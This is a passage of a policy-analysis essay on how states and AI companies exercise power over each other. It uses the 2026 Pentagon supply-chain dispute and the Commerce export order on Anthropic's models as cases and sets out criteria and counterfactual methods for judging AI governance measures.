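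Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the 2018 law for deceptive sabotage. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly describes the law as a potentially coercive tool in government purchasing. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but the point does not depend on that support. If the ruling stands, a supplier that insists on limits risks being given the same label, a much more serious consequence than losing the contract.

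The ruling may be overturned. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and until it does, Anthropic remains a supply-chain risk under the 2018 law but not under the older one.

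### What the Pentagon's threat achieved

The government threatened to take away far more than its own business with Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so even a $2 billion loss would be at least 20 times as large.

Much of this leverage came from other companies. Suppose an aircraft maker earns $500 million a year from the military and saves $5 million by using Claude in its accounts department. If it has to choose, it will drop Claude, even though its accounts have nothing to do with weapons. Hegseth required that choice in his announcement. Judge Lin found that he had no legal authority to require it, and she suspended the measures on 26 March. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about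 working with it, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions anyway. In Dahl's terms, the government had large bases of power (its budget, its purchasing laws and its authority over agencies) and used strong means, but the degree of its power over these contract terms seems to have been low. A single refusal can't establish a probability, since even a company that would usually give in sometimes refuses. The government clearly had more power over contractors and over federal agencies, some of which cut Anthropic off within hours.

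The basis of Anthropic's power was Claude, which Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities", and its means was refusing to supply Claude on his terms. This forced the Pentagon to replace Claude. By June, according to MeriTalk, Michael was saying that the move to other providers, including OpenAI and Google, was about two-thirds complete and causing minimal disruption, though he had a reason to play down any disruption. If he was right, Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but could not stop the Pentagon from buying another company's model for the same purposes.

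The designation may have had its largest effect on companies that never appear in the court record. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a developer may decide not to propose any limits, and its negotiation would then look smooth to an observer, which is another example of the second face of power. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the restrictions in AI developers' military contracts before and after March 2026. If the restrictions became weaker everywhere, including at companies the Pentagon never threatened, the designation probably changed more behaviour than Anthropic's refusal suggests.

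### The export order of June 2026

The second dispute moved much faster. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June. On 10 June someone claimed on social media to have defeated its safety controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Claude Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity model behind it. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, these were the first export controls on specific AI models. As Anthropic understood it, the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from producing dangerous material.

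The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, whether inside or outside the United States. Such a ban is very hard to enforce on a shared online service. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off Americans abroad and still let in foreign nationals living in the United States. Even a passport check that caught 99% of a million foreign users would have let 10,000 through. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, but it disabled both models for everyone that night.

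The degree of the government's power here was close to the maximum, because Anthropic would almost certainly not have withdrawn its best public model three days after launch without an order to restrict access. The company also went further than the order required, excluding Americans because that was the only practical way to exclude foreigners. An order's effect can therefore be wider than its legal scope.

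One likely reason Anthropic complied in June after refusing in February is that the Pentagon had asked it to agree to a contract, which a company may decline, whereas Commerce had issued an order. The time a lawsuit takes also favoured the government. In the military dispute, Anthropic got its first help from a court 17 days after suing. If it had sued on the day of the export order and a judge had acted just as quickly, it would have got its models back on 29 June, one day before Commerce lifted the controls.

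Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic would no longer need a licence. In return, the company made three commitments, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports:

- It would proactively detect and address security risks.
- It would help to develop standards for future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

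Anthropic already had good reasons to do the first. The second is partly a reward, because it gives Anthropic some influence over rules that its competitors may have to follow. The third probably matters most for the balance of power, because it gives the government information about what people do with the models. That information could help catch criminals, but it could also harm users if officials came to treat political opposition as malicious, so someone outside both the government and Anthropic should check what the company reports.

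It's hard to say who gave way at the end, because the commitments are compatible with two explanations. If Commerce would have lifted the controls anyway once Anthropic had dealt with the security problem, the company had little power over the decision. If complaints from American customers forced the department to lift them, then disabling the models for everyone gave Anthropic leverage, whether or not it intended this.

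| | Military dispute | Export order |
|---|---|---|
| Government's bases of power | Military budget, purchasing laws, authority over agencies | Authority to require export licences |
| Government's means | A deadline, threats and exclusion | A binding order |
| What Anthropic did | Kept its two restrictions | Disabled both models, then made three commitments |
| Cost to Anthropic | Military business, and potentially billions in revenue | About two and a half weeks without its newest models |
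| Cost to the American side | Replacing Claude | American users lost access too |

### What the shutdown meant for allies

People in allied countries lost access along with everyone else. The order reportedly covered foreign nationals in general, so it gave close allies none of the preference that the AI Diffusion Rule had given 18 partners. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) said the controls raised doubts about how the United States would police the most powerful AI systems. The Commerce Department and Anthropic made the agreement that ended the freeze, although it determined what companies and public services in dozens of other countries could use.

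Segal warned that the American military relies on models that private companies control. This warning applies even more strongly to Western governments with no leading developer of their own. They can lose access because a company changes its mind, as he also warned, or because the US government orders the company to cut them off. A friendly supplier offers no protection against such an order, since Anthropic objected to the one it received and still switched the models off.

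The shutdown was a mild test of this dependence, because Fable 5 had been public for three days and few hospitals or ministries can have relied on it. A freeze of the same length on a model that had run a country's benefits system for a year would do far more damage. That risk is a good argument for the small national reserves of chips and open-weight models discussed earlier, but a much weaker one for trying to build a national rival to Fable 5.

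### What the usual counts would have missed

National counts of compute and models would not have changed in either dispute, because both sides were American. The United States had the same share of the world's compute and the same number of notable models on 13 June as on 11 June, even though by 13 June nobody outside Anthropic could use two of its best models. Export controls and procurement rules are also sources of power, and an inventory of chips doesn't include them.

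Company rankings would have been misleading too. Anthropic would look weak in a ranking by chips owned, because it rents almost all its compute, and strong in a ranking by model quality, which might suggest that the Pentagon could not do without it. Neither ranking includes the government's legal authority.

A count of close substitutes would have done better. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and it did replace Claude with their models. Mythos was harder to replace because of its unusual hacking ability. Anthropic announced an early version in April, and Judge Lin's ruling cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, soon began to deploy it. At the time, the government was still arguing in court that Anthropic was a danger to national security. This pattern fits the university example, in which the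 cloud company's power depended on whether the lab could go elsewhere. Two models are too few to confirm the pattern, but an analyst could test it by recording how many months a government would need to replace each AI system it uses.

The disputes also show the risk of treating "the government" as one actor. In June, Commerce arranged for Anthropic to help with standards for future models. In September, after Judge Lin's ruling, Michael said that the Pentagon still considered the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. An index with a single entry for the US government would have averaged Commerce's cooperation with the Pentagon's opposition.

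### How states and companies strengthen and weaken each other

A state and a company competing for power can both gain or both lose. The Pentagon gave Anthropic money and a security clearance, which helped the company win other government customers, and Anthropic gave the Pentagon better analysis of intelligence. Each also weakened the other, the Pentagon by excluding Anthropic and Anthropic by refusing to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Both mostly gained from 2024 until late 2025, but both lost something in March 2026.

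Cooperation between a government and an AI company can be more dangerous for citizens than conflict between them. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" and a later government had used Claude to search every American's messages under a broad reading of the law, the state would have gained control over its citizens and the company would have kept its revenue. An analyst who measured only the balance of power between the two would have seen a healthy partnership. In a forecast, nonplus warns of an alliance between a democracy's leader and a top AI company, which would look much the same at first.

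A company that refuses a government demand can therefore check the state's power, but not reliably. Anthropic chose its two restrictions itself, could drop them at any time and had no way to enforce them. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind every supplier and every agency, and voters could hold elected officials responsible for it. Until Congress passes such a law, suppliers' contract terms are among the few limits that go beyond existing law, and under the appeals court's reading the Pentagon can penalise a company for insisting on them.

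### Why one company is not enough

Anthropic is an unusual company that said dropping the restrictions would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. Another developer might have treated them as a bargaining position and dropped them for a better price. Both disputes also involved only one government, the Trump administration, which was already fighting Anthropic in court when it issued the export order. The two cases are therefore not independent, and nobody outside the government can tell whether Commerce would have treated another company's model the same way.

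Public disputes are also a biased sample. Suppose the Pentagon makes the same demand of ten developers, under the same threat, and nine quietly agree while the tenth goes to court. Someone who studied only the court case would conclude that the threat had failed, even though it worked on the other nine. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised such concerns could mean that they gave in quietly, but it could also mean that they had no objection and no threat was needed. An auditor with access to classified contracts would need to compare what each developer first asked for with what it finally signed to tell which explanation is right.

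## Criteria for judging which approach works better

The export order of June 2026 was a success by some standards and a failure by others. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later because of the order. When the Commerce Department first relaxed the order, on 26 June, it let only selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. This would satisfy an official in Washington who wanted the United States to decide who gets the strongest hacking tools, but not an official in Brussels who wanted to fix flaws in hospital software before criminals found them.

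### Whose power, and which distribution

Ranking the strategy-oriented and regulation-oriented families requires first saying whose power matters and how it ought to be distributed. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) usefully distinguishes *concentration*, in which income or influence becomes more unequal, from *permutation*, in which future influence depends less on present influence, so that actors change places.

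Strategy-oriented frameworks mostly try to prevent power from shifting to a rival, while regulation-oriented frameworks mostly try to prevent it from becoming concentrated. Suppose one state has 70% of the world's compute and its rival has 30%. If they swapped shares, the first state's government would consider it a serious loss, but compute would be no more concentrated, because the sum of the squared shares would still be 5,800. If the first state's share instead rose to 90%, its government would welcome the change, but the sum would rise to 8,200. An export control that produced the 90% share would therefore succeed by the standards of strategy-oriented frameworks and fail by those of regulation-oriented ones.

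The most useful criteria to look for are those that apply whatever a rule is meant to achieve. For example, a rule that takes effect too late, or that nobody enforces, disappoints everyone who wanted it.

### Three published sets of criteria

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues judge a society on two dimensions, which together form the Aspiration-Stability Matrix. *Aspiration* is the society's capacity to innovate and flourish, which includes people's freedom to act and a broad spread of opportunities. *Stability* is its capacity to hold together, which requires balanced power, working checks between actors and the ability to absorb shocks.

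| | Low aspiration | High aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| High stability | "Surviving not Thriving": order, but concentrated power and little opportunity | "High Potential": broad opportunity and balanced power |
| Low stability | "Fragile Collapse": severe imbalances and little trust | "Creative Chaos": many ideas and much freedom, but a risk of collapse |

The goal is to reach "High Potential" and stay there, so the right policy depends on where a country starts. Strict licensing of AI developers might help a country in "Creative Chaos", but it would make things worse in one that is already over-regulated. Possible indicators of aspiration include how often people found start-ups and how widely compute is spread geographically. Possible indicators of stability include market concentration and how well accountability works.

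The matrix treats concentrated power inconsistently. Its definition of stability requires that no actor hold too much power, yet its description of "Surviving not Thriving", a high-stability quadrant, includes concentrated power. An orderly dictatorship would therefore count as both stable and unstable. The matrix also scores a whole society, so it can't show whether a particular policy moved that society from one quadrant to another. And it assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, which leaves out the balance of power between states.

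Bostrom and colleagues consider what governance would need if superintelligence were on its way. They don't choose one moral theory. Instead they ask how the special circumstances should change the priorities of people who start from different positions, an approach they compare to a vector field, in which every point has an arrow showing which way to move. If someone now gives economic equality a weight of X, the new circumstances Y might call for a weight of f_Y(X). The result is twelve desiderata (desirable properties) in four groups:

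- **Efficiency:** rapid progress, AI safety, little turbulence, and drastic stabilising measures if the alternative is a global catastrophe.
- **Allocation:** some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk, a small share of resources for causes that are cheap to satisfy and that few people oppose, and enough continuity to avoid unnecessary concentration and permutation.
- **Population:** no mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer, and coordinated decisions about creating new minds.
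- **Process:** wisdom and technical understanding, speed, and the ability to adapt laws and norms.

A good reason to spread power widely is that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. The expected number of lives controlled is one in both cases, but the gamble leaves nine people in ten with no power at all.

The list has no weights, and some of its items conflict. The drastic stabilising measures might include intensive global surveillance or a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton would be the most extreme concentration of power possible, and the continuity item is supposed to limit such concentration. Bostrom and colleagues discuss how AI could undermine consent and accountability, but the property they derive from this is adaptability. A government could be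 wise, quick and adaptable without answering to anyone. They don't claim that the list is complete.

The most practical set comes from ordinary policy evaluation. OECD's *Evaluation Criteria* (2019) revised a list that evaluators of development aid had used since 1991, and that they also apply to domestic policy. It has six criteria:

- **Relevance:** does the policy respond to people's needs, and does it still do so if circumstances change?
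- **Coherence:** is it compatible with other policies?
- **Effectiveness:** does it achieve its objectives, and do results differ between groups?
- **Efficiency:** does it deliver results economically and on time, compared with feasible alternatives?
- **Impact:** what broader effects does it have, including unintended ones?
- **Sustainability:** will the net benefits last?

An evaluator who asked the question about different groups would have found the problem in Brussels, because they would have had to report results for American and European users separately. But none of the six definitions mentions power. An evaluator could record a shift in power under impact, which covers human rights and lasting changes in systems, or could overlook it. Sustainability needs particular care because it is good for a policy's benefits to last, but the emergency powers that produced them may need to end.

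### A working list

The seven criteria below draw on the useful parts of these sets and on the problems that earlier measures ran into. Each has a test that an outside auditor could run.

| Criterion | Observable test |
|---|---|
| Detects the shift in time | The alarm, the decision and the response together take less time than the weaker side has left before it can no longer refuse |
| Changes the distribution | The weaker side's ability to refuse improves by more than it would have without the measure |
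| Avoids a new concentration | Cutting people off from AI requires the agreement of at least as many independent decision-makers as before |
| Survives error and faster progress | The measure still covers the right actors if the data are 30% wrong or AI progresses twice as fast |
| Can be enforced | Most known breaches end in a correction by a stated deadline |
| Can be reversed | After officials discover a mistake, the people affected get back what they lost by a known date |
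| Is accountable to those affected | They can read the reasons and appeal to someone who can overturn the decision |

The test for faster progress can be done with simple arithmetic. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and better methods halve the training compute needed for a given ability every year. After two years, a developer can match the abilities of a model at the threshold with only 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the law doesn't cover the new model. If progress is twice as fast, the same drop in compute takes one year.

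Two of the criteria depend on values. Someone who wants American dominance may accept a new concentration of power in Washington to achieve it, and may not care whether people in other countries can appeal. That person should still want a measure that acts in time, has an effect, tolerates mistakes, is enforceable and can be undone if it backfires.

### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

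The second criterion is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the measure (the *counterfactual*). Comparing the situation before and after the measure is the simplest substitute, but it can be badly misleading.

The AI Diffusion Rule shows why a shift in power that follows a policy should not automatically be credited to it. The Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2025. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, one of its aims was to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The government never enforced the rule's caps, yet the share of the world's AI compute owned by five American companies rose from 63% to 71% between early 2024 and the end of 2025. A few companies may have changed their plans while they expected to have to comply, but enormous spending by American companies is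 a far better explanation for the rise.

A comparison group helps. British cloud customers, for example, use many of the same providers as EU customers but are outside the Digital Markets Act (DMA). An evaluator could ask hospitals in both places whether they could move to another provider within six months, before and after the new cloud duties apply. The estimated effect is

effect = (EU after − EU before) − (UK after − UK before)

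If the share of hospitals that could move rises from 20% to 35% in the EU and from 20% to 30% in Britain, the effect is 15 − 10 = 5 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of the EU alone would give 15 points.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Evaluators can check whether they changed by similar amounts in earlier years, though that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to. The method also fails if the law affects the comparison group. If Amazon offered its new EU exit terms in Britain too, British hospitals would also benefit, and the estimate of the law's effect would be too low.

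Measuring power adds a second counterfactual. Dahl's degree of power is already a difference between what B does if A acts and what B would do if A did nothing. The effect of a policy on A's power is therefore

change in power = (p₁ − p₂ with the policy) − (p₁ − p₂ without it)

In the university example, the cloud company's power over the lab was 0.6. If a policy means that the company's offers and threats raise the chance of a rewrite from 10% to only 30%, its power falls to 0.2. If the policy instead makes the new chip so attractive that the lab would probably rewrite its software anyway, p₂ rises and the company's power also falls, even though the lab does what the company wants. Counting how many labs rewrote their software would not reveal this fall in power.

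The British government's *Resources for evaluating policy in government* (2025) directs officials to guidance on experimental, quasi-experimental and theory-based methods. A regulator could run an experiment by choosing at random which suppliers to inspect first. Difference-in-differences is quasi-experimental because it compares groups that the law happened to create. State AI laws seem to allow another such comparison, between developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, but there may be only two or three developers on each side.

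For a single event such as the June order, evaluators mostly have to use theory-based methods, which test each link in the supposed causal chain. The order was meant to keep dangerous capabilities from people who might misuse them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already find the same software flaws. If that is right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have used another model, and the order did little to prevent such attacks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but an independent laboratory could check the claim by giving Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 the same code.

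### Four measures compared

The table applies the list to the AI Diffusion Rule, the DMA, California's AI safety law and the June 2026 order. "Unknown" marks missing evidence.

| Criterion | AI Diffusion Rule | Digital Markets Act | California's law | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the shift in time | Potentially: exporters needed licences before shipping | Late for cloud computing | No: looks for safety risks, not power | Acted within three days of launch, but on a security concern |
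| Changes the distribution | Unknown: no enforcement of caps | Some new choices for users; effect on power unknown | Unknown | Large at first; lasting effect unknown |
| Avoids a new concentration | No: more US control over other countries' compute | Mostly: the Commission gains authority, but courts can check it | Mostly: gives officials few new powers | No: one department decided who could use the models |
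| Survives error and faster progress | Poorly: fixed caps until 2027 | Partly: flexible designation, but slow procedures | Partly: a fixed compute threshold will age | Fast, but an error would affect every user |
| Can be enforced | Unknown: the government chose not to try | Yes, but slowly | Unknown | Yes: compliance the same day |
| Can be reversed | In practice at once, formally after 18 months | Yes: the Commission has released one service | By the legislature; untested | Yes, after 18 days |
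| Is accountable to those affected | Barely to the countries facing caps | Court appeals and public decisions | Public safety frameworks, but no audits | Very little |

The good and bad entries should be compared by criterion rather than added up, because a total would give every criterion the same weight. The DMA does best on reversal and accountability and worst on speed, while the June order shows almost the opposite pattern.

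The European Commission says the DMA is meant to ensure contestability and fairness in digital markets. Contestability means that rivals have a real chance of displacing a dominant company, which is close to the ability to refuse. Outsiders agree that the law has had some effect. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, welcomed its "tangible impact", and Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review* describes visible changes alongside continuing problems with enforcement. Neither estimates what would have happened without the law.

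The DMA's pace is a more serious weakness. Tech Policy Press reports that many participants in the April 2026 review wanted the DMA's duties expanded to cover AI and cloud computing, but the Commission decided to concentrate on enforcing the existing rules. It has since used those rules to designate two cloud services. But later reviews come only every three years, so the next is due in 2029.

The June order does badly on accountability even for Anthropic, the company most directly affected. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Ordinary licence applications do go to the State, Defense and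 Energy departments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

It is also unclear who raised the alarm. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the process began with information from an Amazon researcher, which Amazon's chief executive passed on to the administration. Kessler would not confirm this and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. Amazon also develops AI models, and although a competitor's warning can be accurate, people outside the government can't judge that without seeing the evaluation.

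Even though the order was lifted, it may have given the government lasting power over companies that never received a letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary framework, under which developers can show the government their models up to 30 days before release. That remark makes the framework less voluntary. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. This is weak evidence of the order's influence, because OpenAI might have agreed without the example of Anthropic.

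The AI Diffusion Rule also did poorly on accountability, though Congress eventually got some answers. In November 2025, six months after the government announced it would not enforce the rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren formally asked the GAO, Congress's audit office, to examine that decision, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Countries that had faced caps had no comparable way to challenge the rule itself.

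### How the ranking changes with the conditions

The pace of AI progress and the trustworthiness of the government can each reverse the ranking. Suppose a harmful power shift would cost society 100 units. A general law would prevent 60 of them but takes four years to have any effect. A power to issue immediate orders would prevent 50, but there is a probability m that officials misuse it, at a cost of 200. The expected value of having that power is

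50 − 200m

The shift can still be reversed after four years if progress is slow, but if progress is fast, it becomes permanent after two years and the law is useless.

| | Trusted government (m = 10%) | Untrusted government (m = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Law 60, orders 30 | Law 60, orders −30 |
| Fast progress | Law 0, orders 30 | Law 0, orders −30 |

The law is better when progress is slow, even if nobody ever misuses orders. When progress is fast, orders are better only if the chance of misuse is below 25%. In the last case, neither option is any good, and adding emergency powers is worse than doing nothing.

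The figures are invented, but they show what each side has to justify. Supporters of executive action against a sudden AI breakthrough have to defend an estimate of how likely officials are to abuse that power, while supporters of legislation have to explain why it would arrive in time. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the possibility of slowing AI development until ordinary procedures can keep up. In the example, a credible way to delay the permanent shift by just over two years would restore the law's value to 60.

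The number of leading actors also affects which approach works better. Denying technology to a rival works only if every capable supplier takes part. If each supplier independently cooperates with a probability of 80%, the chance that all of them do is 64% with two other suppliers and 26% with six. Export controls therefore become less effective as more countries learn to make advanced chips or models. Deterrence also becomes harder, because there are more projects to watch.

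General rules are less sensitive to the number of companies, since a law can cover a hundred as easily as three, although inspecting more of them costs more. But the number does affect which rules work. A right to switch suppliers is very useful if there are ten good ones and almost useless if there is only one. With few suppliers, a regulator has to supervise them directly or require them to serve customers on fair terms. The problem is hardest for a government that trusts neither its rivals nor its own future leaders when there are only two or three top developers, because it needs to supervise those developers closely but has good reason to worry about who does the supervising.

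### Combining the approaches

One response to uncertainty about these conditions is to use both families at once. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) defends a related idea for international governance. It prefers many overlapping bodies to one central authority, because the others can continue if one fails and their different approaches provide natural experiments. If two oversight systems each detect 60% of dangerous shifts, and their errors are independent, together they detect 1 − 0.4² = 84%. If both rely on the same company's reports, they may miss the same shifts, and the second system would then add very little.

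Duplication helps with detection, but duplicated responses may work against each other. Reddie sees a growing tension between governing AI by controlling access and governing it through innovation, diffusion and competition. Suppose ten cybersecurity firms compete, and the government lets only three "trusted partners" use a model that finds flaws twice as fast. Customers will move to those three. If the restriction lasts a year, some of the other seven may close before it ends, leaving the competition authority to deal with a lasting concentration caused by a temporary security measure.

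Access controls also give AI companies more power over their users. Reddie points out that developers become gatekeepers because they have to monitor customers and judge their intentions. Anthropic, for example, began requiring 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. This is a sensible precaution against hackers, but it creates a store of sensitive records that a government could demand and that privacy law would normally discourage keeping.

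Supplier limits on government use of AI create another tension. According to Chatham House, a national security directive in June 2026 required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their tools. This removes a possible obstacle in a conflict with another state, but also one of the few checks on what the government does with AI at home. Coordination cannot reconcile these two effects, so a legislature has to decide which uses to forbid by law instead of leaving the matter to contracts.

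Other conflicts are easier to reduce. A general law could allow emergency orders with conditions. An order might lapse after 14 days unless an independent panel confirms it. The company would see the evidence, and the public would get a summary. The order could exempt allied safety institutes and hospitals that meet agreed security standards. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process, so at least one likely target of such orders accepts the principle.

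In the numerical example, suppose the panel prevents three-quarters of misuses, which reduces m from 40% to 10%, but also blocks a fifth of the justified orders. The expected value under fast progress and an untrusted government becomes

0.8 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 20

instead of −30. The result depends on the panel staying independent. If the president can replace its members, m goes back towards 40%, but the panel may still block or delay some justified orders. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn of a related failure in which committees multiply and decisions stall, and they recommend that central bodies be small and have real authority. A panel of five judges with secure jobs and a 14-day deadline fits that description better than a council on which every department has a seat.
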